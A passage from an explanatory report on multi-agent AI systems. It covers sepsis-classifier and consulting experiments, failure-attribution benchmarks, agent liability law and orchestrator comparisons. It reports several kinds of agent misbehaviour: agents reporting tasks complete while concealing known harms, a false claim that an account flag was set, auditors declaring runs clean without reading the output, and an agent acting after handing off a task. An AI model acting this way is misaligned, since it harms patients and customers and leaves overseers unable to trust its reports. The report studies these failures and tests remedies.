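Suppose the classifier keeps to the budget instead. Discharging all 100 patients costs $50,000, and each treatment adds $3,500. A total budget of $100,000 therefore pays for 14 treatments, so even a perfect classifier could find only half the patients with sepsis. The agents have both goals and must choose how far to miss each one.

A poor classifier can still have high sensitivity. A program that treats everybody has 100% sensitivity but costs $4,000 per patient, while a perfect classifier would have the same sensitivity at $1,480. In Shen and colleagues' version of the task, single agents on Claude Opus 4.5 mostly wrote a simple prompt that treated every patient by default.

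### How many more patients the teams missed

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five models. On Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the basic team's classifiers were about 59 percentage points less sensitive than a single agent's, which means they missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. The gap was 36 points on Opus 4.7 and 35 on Opus 4.6, but only about 5 on Opus 4.1 and 1 on Sonnet 4.6.

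The Mythos Preview teams did so badly that a decision to save money can hardly be the whole explanation. The most effective remedy raised their sensitivity by 84 percentage points. Since sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, the basic teams must have averaged 16% or less, which is at most four or five of the 28 patients. A program that treated 14 patients at random would find about four and still meet the budget. Individual runs may have differed widely, but the average suggests that many teams delivered software that did not work and that nobody had tried out.

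### Testing, discovering and fixing

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychological studies of bystanders in emergencies. A single agent building the whole classifier has no other agent that might check it. In a team, a coder whose module loads patient records has finished once the records load correctly. No coder is assigned to check whether the assembled program finds patients with sepsis.

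The researchers looked for three steps in the agents' transcripts:

- **Testing.** An agent ran the complete classifier on real records from the task and looked at its decisions.
- **Discovering harm.** An agent saw the classifier failing patients, for example by missing 25 of 28 sepsis cases.
- **Attempting a fix.** An agent that had seen the harm changed the code or asked another agent to change it.

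Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and could mark a step as taken only if it quoted a passage as proof. Reading another agent's test report did not count as testing, and working out that the two goals conflicted did not count as discovering harm. Some agents saw harm and did not try to fix it. They could deflect it by naming another agent that should make the repair, or rationalise it by arguing that it needed no repair. Others reported their task as complete without mentioning the problem.

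A run counted as tested if any agent tested the classifier, so a team had nine chances and a single agent had one. But the basic teams on Mythos Preview tested less often than single agents, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it after discovering it. Across the five models, an agent discovered harm in about 27% of the basic teams' runs.

If the missing steps explain the missed patients, a team and a single agent that took the same steps should produce about equally sensitive classifiers. Srinivasan and colleagues checked this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference in sensitivity between teams and single agents remains after adjusting for the steps they took. They used 1,054 runs from all five models, including runs with some of the remedies.

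| Runs adjusted for | Single agent's advantage over the basic team |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the model | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and discovery | 16.8 points |
| Testing, discovery and attempted fixes | 3.9 points |

The three steps therefore account for (24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1, or 84%, of the gap. The remaining 3.9 points could be chance. Most of the reduction comes when the analysis adds attempted fixes, although each step's share depends on the order in which the steps are added. By the same estimates, runs in which agents tested, found harm and tried to fix it scored about 28 points higher than runs with none of these steps. Runs in which agents found harm and left it alone scored about 8 points lower, presumably because those classifiers had serious flaws.

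The 84% share is less certain than the 24.1-point gap. Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned runs to a team or a single agent, so they can say that this arrangement caused the gap. They could not assign whether agents tested their work, and teams that tested may also have been more careful and written better modules. The labelling model also knew each run's final result. It was told not to let this influence its labels, but it may have looked harder for missed steps in runs that went badly. The share also varies by model. It is 56% on Opus 4.7, 79% on Mythos Preview and more than 100% on Opus 4.6.

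### Remedies for the team

The table shows how much four of the twelve remedies changed sensitivity relative to the basic team, in percentage points. The first column gives the single agent's advantage for comparison.

| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +54.2 | +53.5 | +78.9 | +84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +15.9 | +15.8 | +23.1 | +29.0 |
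| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | −2.8 | +7.3 | +37.6 | +36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | +6.3 | +10.5 | −0.6 | +10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +5.3 | +15.9 | +19.1 |

Peer review did not reliably help. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing each other, and the manager reviewing everyone. They tried each version both with ordinary instructions and with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A likely reason review fell short is that it began when a coder submitted one module. Other modules might not exist yet then, so the reviewer could not see how the finished classifier would affect patients.

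The manager used the group chat to post who was building what and how the modules should connect, and the coders could ask questions and point out problems there. The chat helped considerably with Mythos Preview and somewhat with Opus 4.7, but not with Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Better models may make better use of a chat, but two successes out of five are weak evidence for that.

Another remedy required any coder that noticed a safety problem to escalate it to the manager, which then decided what to do. This did not close the gap either, and the set-up suggests two reasons. The rule made the manager responsible for the result but did not require any agent to check it, and a coder that never ran the complete classifier had no problem to report. If a report did arrive, the manager had no tools for editing files, so it would have had to hand the repair to a coder.

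The opposite approach was to tell every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, whichever module it came from. This was also unreliable, because each coder could still leave the check to the other seven.

A designated safety lead worked much better. The manager made one of the eight coders responsible for ensuring that the assembled classifier met the safety goal. The lead could change any file, including other coders' modules. Sensitivity rose by an average of 26.4 points across the models, slightly more than the single agent's advantage. Testing, discovery and attempted fixes account for 76% of this gain.

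The authority to change any module lets the lead fix mismatches between modules directly. Suppose the small language model outputs "high risk", but another coder's module accepts only "treat" and discharges every other patient. The module passes its tests because that coder wrote them using "treat". A lead that can only send comments has to persuade the coder to reopen a finished task, while a lead with editing rights can correct the line and rerun the classifier.

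The strong link between attempted fixes and sensitivity supports this explanation. But Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead that could only report problems, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the lead's authority and how much from naming a single agent.

Like Seymour in Anthropic's shop, the lead ran on the same model as the agents it checked. But the lead could run the classifier and count the missed patients itself instead of relying on another agent's report.

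The manager wrote a **safety document** setting out the whole system's safety requirements before dividing the work, and every coder received a copy. Sensitivity rose by an average of 15.2 points, but the three steps explain only 6% of that rise. The coders did not test more or discover more harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made them more cautious within their own modules, for instance by treating a patient when the record is unclear.

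Teams with both the document and the lead did best overall, with an average gain of 31.8 points. On every model, they scored near the upper end of the range for single agents. That range includes single agents whose instructions had two extra sentences saying they were responsible for the system's safety. Without those agents in the comparison, a team might have looked better just because its instructions mentioned safety more often. The combination also improved the worst runs, which a hospital would care about more than the average.

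All these gains cost the hospital money, because each additional treatment raises the average cost per patient, taken over 100 patients, by $35. On Mythos Preview, the 84-point gain meant finding at least 23 more patients with sepsis. Treating them adds at least $805 to that average, and more if the classifier also flags people without sepsis for treatment.

### News articles and consulting proposals

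In a second software task, the agents write a program that recommends 50 of 90 news articles. At most 5% of the recommendations may be misinformation, and the list should attract at least five million views in total. Even the 50 most popular articles reach only about 4.3 million views, and 72% of them are misinformation. A full list can't meet the accuracy goal either, because only 45 of the 90 articles are genuine, so at least five of any 50 are false, or 10%.

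The basic teams recommended more misinformation than single agents, by 12 to 17 points on four models. The difference was only 3 points on Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap in the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that a small gap on one task does not guarantee a small gap on another, and that an operator cannot predict a team's behaviour by testing a single agent.

Diffusion of responsibility explains much less of the gap on this task. Testing, discovery and attempted fixes account for 16% of the average gap, which could be due to chance. An agent discovered harm in only about 7% of the basic teams' runs, and never on Mythos Preview. A larger experiment would probably not change the result, because the estimates are fairly precise and the effect is small. Even on Opus 4.7, where the share is highest, it is only 21%, so most of the gap has some other cause.

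The remedies also ranked differently. The safety lead alone reduced misinformation by an average of 1.5 points, while the document alone reduced it by 5.3. Using both was again the most reliable remedy and brought teams within a few points of a single agent, except on Opus 4.6, where an 8-point gap remained.

In the third set of tasks, agents write a consulting proposal for one of ten clients, whose requests range from waste management at a car plant to evading sanctions. In a team of eleven or twelve, the agents exchange ideas through private messages, and a communications director updates the proposal after each round. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rates the proposal's ethics from 1 to 7, using the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude.

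Teams on Opus 4.1 made clearly less ethical proposals than single agents did. Adding an ethics lead with authority over the team, outside the normal chain of delegation, raised the teams' scores above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised them further. Opus 4.7 also had a gap in some conditions, but the gap was smaller on the other three models.

Missing ratings make some of these comparisons hard to interpret. When the instructions put business first, the researchers had to exclude as many as 124 of 150 single-agent runs on Sonnet 4.6 because there was no proposal to rate. If the agent had declined to write one, the analysis omits its most cautious responses and understates the gap between single agents and teams. On Opus 4.7, 81 of 150 single-agent runs had no rating, mostly because calls to the judging model failed. In the main analysis, the Opus 4.7 gap was 0.81 points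 for a team with no hierarchy and 0.95 for one with managers, but in the four scenarios with complete data it was 0.68 and 0.51.

### Is the single agent the right standard?

Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the target because it shows what a fully informed, well-trained decision-maker would do with the same goals. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of dividing the work, but the single agent's choice is not necessarily correct. The figures for Mythos Preview imply that its single agents found at most 75% of sepsis patients on average, far below the stated goal. With the combined remedy, the team's rate was about 25 percentage points higher than theirs.

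A hospital might also have good reasons to keep a classifier closer to its budget, since money spent treating healthy people can't be spent on other patients. If the goals conflict, the hospital should decide which one gives way before anyone writes the code. Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately made the goals conflict to reveal the agents' priorities. In a project where a competent team could meet both goals, testing the complete program might improve safety without raising costs, and the gap between teams and single agents could be larger or smaller.

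All five models also come from one developer. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap between single agents and teams with two older OpenAI models, although single agents using one of those models already scored low on ethics, which left little room for a team to do worse.

Other developers' models can also react to the presence of other agents, for example by conforming to a wrong answer. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) told models that other AI agents had agreed on a wrong answer. With two simulated agents, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of tasks fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never conformed. Conforming is different from skipping a check, so the result doesn't show whether a GPT-5.4 team would test its classifier. But models differed greatly in how they responded to other agents, which is a good reason to repeat the sepsis experiment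 with other model families.

The value of a leader also depends on the task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user but shared resources. When the agents shared a budget, a designated team leader and clear priorities improved results. For group food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than running them again.

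### Staying in role and owning the whole result

The coders that ignored the finished classifier were following their instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this is often desirable, because developers train agents to follow instructions closely and an agent that takes initiative outside its task can do harm. The repair agent on the computing cluster stayed in role when it left the faulty canary alone. That was a mistake, but an agent that habitually changed every deployment that looked wrong could just as easily have ruined a release it knew nothing about.

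If all eight coders are free to rewrite any file, they could also overwrite each other's work. A single lead reduces this risk, but it can still edit a module while the module's author is working on it. Starting the lead's final check after the coders have finished would be safer but would make the project longer.

Giving one agent authority over everything is also easier in a coding project than in a company's accounts. The lead can change a module, run the classifier and restore the old version if the result is worse. At the wholesaler with invoice 4417, a lead that could change contracts, invoices and payments would remove the protection of separate permissions. Naming it as responsible would also not settle who is legally liable for its mistakes.

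The wholesaler could give its lead the narrower power to check the whole request and hold the refund until it has evidence that the customer paid. The lead would not need to edit the invoice or send money. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this, and it would work less well for a hospital, which would still need a working classifier after the lead held back a faulty one.

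## Tracing which agent caused a failure, and who answers for it

After a failure, a company has to find the step that caused it, decide which agent or tool to change, and settle who owes the customer something. Each of these questions can have a different answer. Making one agent responsible for a result does not show which agent went wrong, and no agent can compensate a customer.

In this made-up example, a builder who has ordered grey and white tiles from a wholesaler writes that the grey ones are no longer needed. The wholesaler built its own orchestrator but rents its order agent from a software supplier.

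1. The orchestrator reads the builder's message about order 8815.
2. It hands the task to the order agent with the words "Customer wants to cancel on order 8815, please handle".
3. The order agent cancels the whole order.
4. The orchestrator tells the builder that the cancellation went through.

The white tiles never arrive, and the builder pays $4,000 in wages to workers who have no tiles to lay.

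The vague handoff in step 2 caused the failure, since a precise one would have prevented it. But the cancellation tool may be the best thing to change. If it refused any request that did not list the items, it would also catch vague handoffs from other agents. The wholesaler has to answer for the missing tiles because the builder bought them from the wholesaler, even if the wholesaler can later recover some of the money from the supplier.

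### Naming the decisive step

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether language models can find the step that caused a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a set of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the decisive error and the agent that made it. Of these runs, 126 come from automatically generated teams and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-built team with an orchestrator.

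An error is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to fit. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts:

t* = min { t : correcting step t makes the run succeed }

On order 8815, a precise handoff in step 2 would have saved the white tiles, and so would a question from the order agent in step 3 about which tiles to cancel. The rule picks step 2 because it came first.

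The benchmark paper tests three ways of using a language model to find the error in a log: reading the whole log at once and naming the faulty step, checking one step at a time until it finds the error, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contains the error. The table compares these methods with random guessing and with EMFA, a method from October 2026. None of the methods had access to the correct answer to the original task.

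| Method | Right agent, hand-built team | Right step, hand-built team | Right agent, generated teams | Right step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| One step at a time | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Repeated halving | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

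All three original methods were worse than random guessing at finding the step in the generated teams' runs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report somewhat higher original step accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% for the two parts of the benchmark.

Newer models alone have not solved the problem. *DeFA* (2026) repeated the original methods with the recent model GLM-5.2, and the method that reads the whole log at once still found the right step in only 17.9% of the 184 runs. The paper's own method found the right step in 52.7% and the right agent in 72.3%. EMFA's step accuracy over all 184 runs works out at about 45%, although it used the much older GPT-4o.

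DeFA first works out which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces the error along these links. In one run, a web-browsing agent fetched a film ranking at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared it with a second ranking and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was in tenth place. The answer given at step 19 was therefore five shared films instead of six. The fetched ranking was correct, so DeFA identified step 16 as the source of the error. When the researchers removed the maps of these links, DeFA's accuracy in identifying the faulty step fell to 36.4%.

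DeFA still does badly on long runs, finding the right step in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps. Its extra complexity may not be worthwhile for a developer who just wants to know where to start reading. It came within three steps of the error in 71.7% of all runs, compared with 68.5% for reading the whole log at once.

A link between two steps also does not show which of them went wrong. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a program that correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. BLADE therefore checks whether each agent used its source faithfully, introduced an error, or passed on an existing one. Adding these checks to the links raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets of runs where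 the researchers tested them.

Some much higher scores come from a test that uses inserted errors, which seem easier to spot than natural ones. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. On 300 of these runs, DeFA found the right step in 80.3%, but even reading the whole log at once found it in 69.7%.

Guo and colleagues also found that in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, the inserted step left a clue because it was the only one that did not match the orchestrator's record of its instructions. They removed that record before testing BLADE. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also reports that such surface cues limit the benchmark. A company should therefore expect results closer to those on Who&When, whose failures occurred naturally.

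### Failures without one decisive step

These benchmarks assume that every failure has a decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif tested this on 596 failed runs of a single customer-service agent. They replayed each run to find the first database change that made the customer's goal impossible to achieve, and only 66 runs (11.1%) had one.

In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have done the task. The convention is to label the point where it gave up, which is normally near the end. A rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on these runs, so a high score on such data can mean very little.

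It is also hard to decide which agent is at fault when none of them makes a necessary check, such as whether the customer had paid invoice 4417. The log then shows no wrong step because the error is a step that nobody took. An investigator could blame the orchestrator for not assigning the check, the billing agent for approving the refund without it, or the payments agent for sending the money.

Experts disagree even about ordinary errors. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experienced AI engineers independently marked every step they considered faulty in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some disagreements came from different ideas of a good plan. For example, one engineer might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would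 accept starting with code.

In and colleagues conclude that models had looked bad at this task mainly because benchmarks accepted only one answer. They ran each model several times, ranked the steps by how often it named them, and compared this with the engineers' ranking. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the short runs of generated teams, against 0.31 for random guessing. It scored only 0.44 on the hand-built team's runs, which averaged 33 steps, so some of the difficulty remains even when several answers count. A company would probably find a short list of suspect steps more useful than one confident answer.

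### Testing a cause by running the task again

A log can show that a vague handoff came before a wrong cancellation, but not that the handoff caused it. The order agent might have cancelled everything even with clear instructions. Most of the methods above don't test this. EMFA's last stage, for example, asks a model whether correcting a step would have helped, without running the corrected version.

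Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a claim about causes needs such a run. As in Andon Labs' replays, the investigator continues from a saved moment, here just before the suspect step, but changes only what the agent sees. For order 8815, the wholesaler could copy its system as it was before the handoff, then send the order agent the original, vague handoff twenty times and "cancel the grey tiles only" twenty times. Both need repeating because the same model can respond differently to the same text. The wording made the difference if the agent cancels the white tiles in 18 of the 20 runs with the vague handoff and in one of the 20 with the clear one.

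Restoring the state exactly is hard because a saved copy can omit something that affects later steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved copies of a test environment at 24 points, with tools that failed at random, and continued from each copy with a fixed program instead of a model. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run, and at 20%, 20 did. The copies were identical to the saved state, but that state did not include the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. When the researchers saved that position too, all 24 continuations matched the original run.

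The task's final result was the same in every case, so a company that compares only outcomes would not have noticed. For most disputes about an order, repeated runs with similar behaviour are probably enough. The copied system must also have no connection to real customers or payments, or the investigation could cancel the order again.

### An auditor that has to cite its evidence

EAIR's auditor looks for a broken organisation-wide rule instead of a single decisive step. It uses GPT-5.6 Sol and receives the record of a run and the company's policies and permissions. For each problem, it must show that the four criteria for an interaction failure are met, cite the steps that prove it and propose a repair.

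Ma and colleagues tested the auditor on 100 runs from their five simulated companies. In 44 runs, the failure that the company was built to study had occurred. The auditor reported a problem in all 44 without being told which runs they were.

The auditor's report has a strict format, and software checks that every cited step exists and that every quotation matches it. Of its 81 findings, 80 passed. When the same model received a short prompt and wrote in free text, only 42 of its 87 findings passed. The strict format made the findings easier for a developer to check, but it did not help the model detect failures, since the free-text reports also identified a problem in all 44 runs. Some of the improvement came from the test setup, because the strict version let the auditor validate its report before submitting it.

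A conclusion can be wrong even when its citation is valid. The best system in *Fine-MFA* (2026), a test on agents that also handle images, was GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex tools. It scored 75.7 out of 100 for supporting its claims with evidence but 39.3 for locating the original error.

The choice of model for the auditor also matters. With the same format, DeepSeek V4 Pro reported a problem in all 44 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 41, and Grok 4.20 in only 18. Grok often sent a command to inspect the record, then declared the run clean before the output arrived. It is worth logging the auditor's own actions, because that log is how this error was found.

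The auditor also reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs without the intended failure. Some of these problems are real, because a team can follow the one rule used to define that failure, such as keeping a customer's credits under $40, and still break another. Sixteen of the 33 runs come from the contract-review company, where the approver almost never learned who had reviewed the contract, even in runs that ended safely.

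In another run, the customer's credits stayed below the cap, but an agent promised a locked price and priority support, which it had no tool to grant. A second agent told the customer that the support flag was already on the account, although the account had no record of either promise.

A log can attribute a failure to the wrong agent. In another case, an escalation agent handed a customer to the billing agent but kept working, wrote the final reply and closed the ticket. The software recorded the billing agent as the sender and logged the missed target and the manager's warning against it.

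Ma and colleagues chose these cases because they were easy to trace, so the cases do not show how many of the 33 reports were justified. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, rated all 37 findings in these runs as supported by the evidence, but a human check would be more convincing. In the 100 retests of the repaired companies, Ma and colleagues themselves examined all 30 reports of problems beyond the intended failure, including the nine about customer credits. They accepted 14 as other interaction risks and 14 as operational failures, and judged two unproven.

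### What the log has to contain

Neither a person nor an auditor can trace a failure through a log that omits who received a message. Ma and colleagues also gave their auditor 100 runs from the MAST collection, and every run had at least one step that didn't name a recipient. A useful log for order 8815 would contain the following.

| Entry | On order 8815 | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
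| The requester and the original request | The builder's message about the grey tiles | Whether a handoff changed the request |
| The authority for each action | The builder may cancel items on this order | Whether the agent was allowed to act |
| Sender, recipient and exact text of each handoff | "Customer wants to cancel on order 8815, please handle" | What each agent knew |
| The version of each record that an agent read | Version 3, with both colours | Whether the agent relied on a stale read |
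| Each change, with the values before and after | Grey and white tiles, from "open" to "cancelled" | What the company has to restore |
| The version of each model, set of instructions and tool | The order agent's June release | Whether an update introduced the fault |

The software that carries out the actions should write these entries, because an agent's own account may be wrong. The requester and permissions should come from the login system, as in EAIR's repair for employee records. The software also has to record which agent acted, not which one was supposed to have the task, as the ticket closed under billing's name shows.

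A log of actions still doesn't show which required actions the agents skipped. The wholesaler therefore needs a list of the checks each kind of request requires, such as proof of payment before a refund. Software can then report any refund that has no payment check in the log, even if no agent noticed.

Keeping full handoffs creates a privacy risk because they contain customers' messages and sometimes private records. The company could restrict access to the full text and delete it once customers can no longer bring claims.

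### Who answers in law

The wholesaler (the deployer of the agents), the supplier of the order agent, and the developer of the underlying model may share responsibility for the cancelled tiles. The builder will normally turn to the wholesaler, because the two have a contract.

A deployer cannot easily avoid responsibility by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot told a customer travelling after a grandmother's death that they could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying the ticket. Another page of the airline's website ruled out such claims after the trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including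 interest and fees.

The Air Canada decision came from a small-claims tribunal, does not bind other courts, and concerned wrong information from one chatbot. But its reasoning does not depend on how many programs produced the answer, so the airline would probably have had no better defence if an orchestrator had passed the question to a fares agent.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) compares AI agents with human ones, such as employees and brokers. Companies control human agents through pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. Kolt argues that these methods may work poorly on AI agents, which do not respond to rewards and penalties as people do and may act too quickly for anyone to supervise. The wholesaler cannot fine its order agent, for example. Liability changes behaviour only if it falls on a person or company that can repair the agent, restrict it or stop using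 it.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and extends liability to companies further up the supply chain. Its rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put the rules into national law. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products.

Under the new rules, an injured person can claim from the manufacturer of a defective product and from the maker of a defective component that caused the defect. If both are liable, the injured person can demand the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. Courts can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and must presume the product defective if the defendant refuses. A manufacturer that withholds its agents' logs could therefore lose on the question of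 whether its product was defective.

The builder could not use the directive to recover $4,000 in wages, because it covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. The directive matters more for systems like the sepsis classifier. If a company sold such a program and a defect in it harmed a patient, the patient might have a claim against that company and the supplier of a faulty component.

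### One owner or shared liability

Inside the wholesaler, one named employee could be accountable for each business object. The employee accountable for order 8815 would hear about the builder's complaint, decide what to do and have the authority to reinstate the tiles. This works even if nobody has yet established which agent went wrong, which helps a lot because the best methods find the right step in about half of runs. It also makes employees less likely to assume that someone else is responsible.

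The arrangement becomes unfair if the owner is blamed for failures they had no power to prevent. An employee who answers for 5,000 orders cannot read every handoff, and may be unable to change an agent that the company rents. One request can also involve several objects, as the refund on invoice 4417 involved an invoice, a contract and a payment. One owner, most sensibly the invoice's, would have to answer for the whole request to avoid an escalation loop among the owners.

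When companies share liability, the supplier has more reason to fix its order agent than if only the wholesaler pays. The supplier knows how the agent handles vague instructions and can correct the fault for all its customers at once. Sharing liability also helps a small wholesaler, which may be unable to cover a large loss alone.

Dividing the bill is the hard part, because the supplier can blame the vague handoff, the wholesaler can reply that a competent order agent would have asked which tiles to cancel, and both have a point. If the builder had to prove each company's share before receiving anything, pursuing the $4,000 would probably not be worth the expense.

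Making each company liable for the whole loss, as the EU directive does for the harm it covers, leaves the companies to settle that argument without involving the customer. The wholesaler could get much the same result by contract. It would pay the builder at once, and its agreement with the supplier would set out how they divide such losses, which logs each must keep, and who pays if one of them cannot produce its log.

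## Experiments comparing a central orchestrator with other arrangements

The wholesaler has found the vague handoff on order 8815 but still doesn't know whether it needed an orchestrator. A single agent, or two agents writing to each other directly, might have cancelled the right tiles. Researchers can test this by giving the same tasks and models to teams organised in different ways.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements:

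- **Single agent.** One agent does everything.
- **Independent.** Three agents work separately, and another step joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised.** An orchestrator directs three specialists for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralised.** Three agents debate for three rounds and look for a consensus.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the specialists, who can also write to each other.

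The experiments tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same tools and instructions for every arrangement. Each attempt used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens in total, whether it involved one agent or several, so agents that exchanged many messages had fewer tokens left for the task itself.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with an orchestrator | Relative change with independent agents |
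|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |

Over the six tasks, the single agent averaged 45.5% and the orchestrated team 43.9%, but the differences between tasks were very large. Financial questions divide well, because one specialist can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings. Crafting is hard to divide. A single agent made a diorite wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The orchestrated team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, before a third crafted the wall.

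All four kinds of team gained at least 57% on financial analysis and lost at least 39% on crafting, the two tasks with the largest effects. The task therefore explains more of the difference than the presence of an orchestrator does. The office tasks, which involve calendars, emails and customer records, are closest to the work in earlier sections. Debating agents did slightly better on them than a single agent (+6%), and an orchestrator made almost no difference.

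The budgets may have been less equal than Kim and colleagues intended. A single agent could take at most ten steps, while the orchestrator's three specialists could take 45 between them. On tasks where the single agent and the orchestrated team succeeded about equally often, the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so the team must have used more tokens overall. Any such imbalance favoured the teams, so the results in which they did worse than the single agent are more convincing than those in which they did better.

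Kim and colleagues also suggest that extra agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their statistical support for this is weak. The result they call most robust is that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does well, which is unsurprising. The term for shrinking gains from extra agents is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The command-line tasks also don't fit the rule, because a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time, yet adding an orchestrator made the result worse.

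### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, debating agents by 7.8 and orchestrated teams by 4.4. They attribute the difference to checking, since an orchestrator can examine a specialist's result before using it, while nobody examines the work of independent agents.

These figures estimate, from the text of each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused, so they do not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Oddly, independent agents have the highest figure, although they never communicate and Kim and colleagues count no coordination failures among them. After adjustment for other factors, the amplification figure had no significant effect of its own on success (p = 0.658).

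The rates of each type of mistake are better evidence that an orchestrator catches some errors. Agents failed to use facts established earlier at a rate of 8.3% with an orchestrator and 24.1% when they worked independently. Letting specialists also write to each other seems to undo part of this benefit. The rate of coordination failures, such as conflicting assignments, was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

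### Newer models and stronger specialists

Kim and colleagues repeated the web-research test with three newer models. With an orchestrator, success rose from 45% to 48% on GPT-5.2, from 36% to 44% on Gemini 3.0 Pro and from 34% to 48% on Gemini 3.0 Flash. The older models had gained nothing from an orchestrator on this task, so better models may benefit more from one. But this was a single benchmark, and all three models are now out of date. For each of the three models, a formula fitted to the earlier results wrongly predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best.

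The specialists' strength mattered more than the orchestrator's. On the web-research task, a team with a weaker Claude model directing stronger ones answered 42% of the questions correctly, compared with 37% when a stronger model directed weaker ones. OpenAI and Google models showed the same pattern, with differences of 2 and 5 points. A company that can afford strong models for only one of the two roles might therefore do better to use them as specialists, although differences this small could be due to chance.

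Larger teams also use more tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a paper on agents that build web applications, reports that total token use kept rising as the team grew, although use per agent was lowest at about eight agents. Tokens per agent are a poor guide to the best team size because they do not show whether the application was any better.

### Consulting teams with and without a hierarchy

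Shen and colleagues, who designed the sepsis task, also varied the structure of simulated consulting teams. They sampled 90 teams of three to 16 agents. Some had a hierarchy, some one central agent, some neither, and some random connections. Structure had little effect on how ethical the proposals were, though hierarchies and central agents slightly lowered both ethics and business scores.

Dividing the work at all made a much bigger difference. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than teams' proposals on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents sometimes refused to write a proposal, which counted as ethical, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters also scored single agents' proposals higher, giving them an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the teams' proposals.

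Agents with broad roles often raised ethical concerns by email. The agents working on narrow parts, such as financial projections, ignored these emails and then stopped writing to the senders. This can happen without an orchestrator, and an orchestrator could make the same mistake by leaving an objection out of the final proposal.

The gap also depended on the model. Opus 4.5 nearly closed it on the consulting and sepsis tasks but not on the news task. Large gaps reappeared on the sepsis task when Srinivasan and colleagues tested newer Claude models in teams whose coders could not message each other. Better training of individual models therefore may not fix their teams.

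### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

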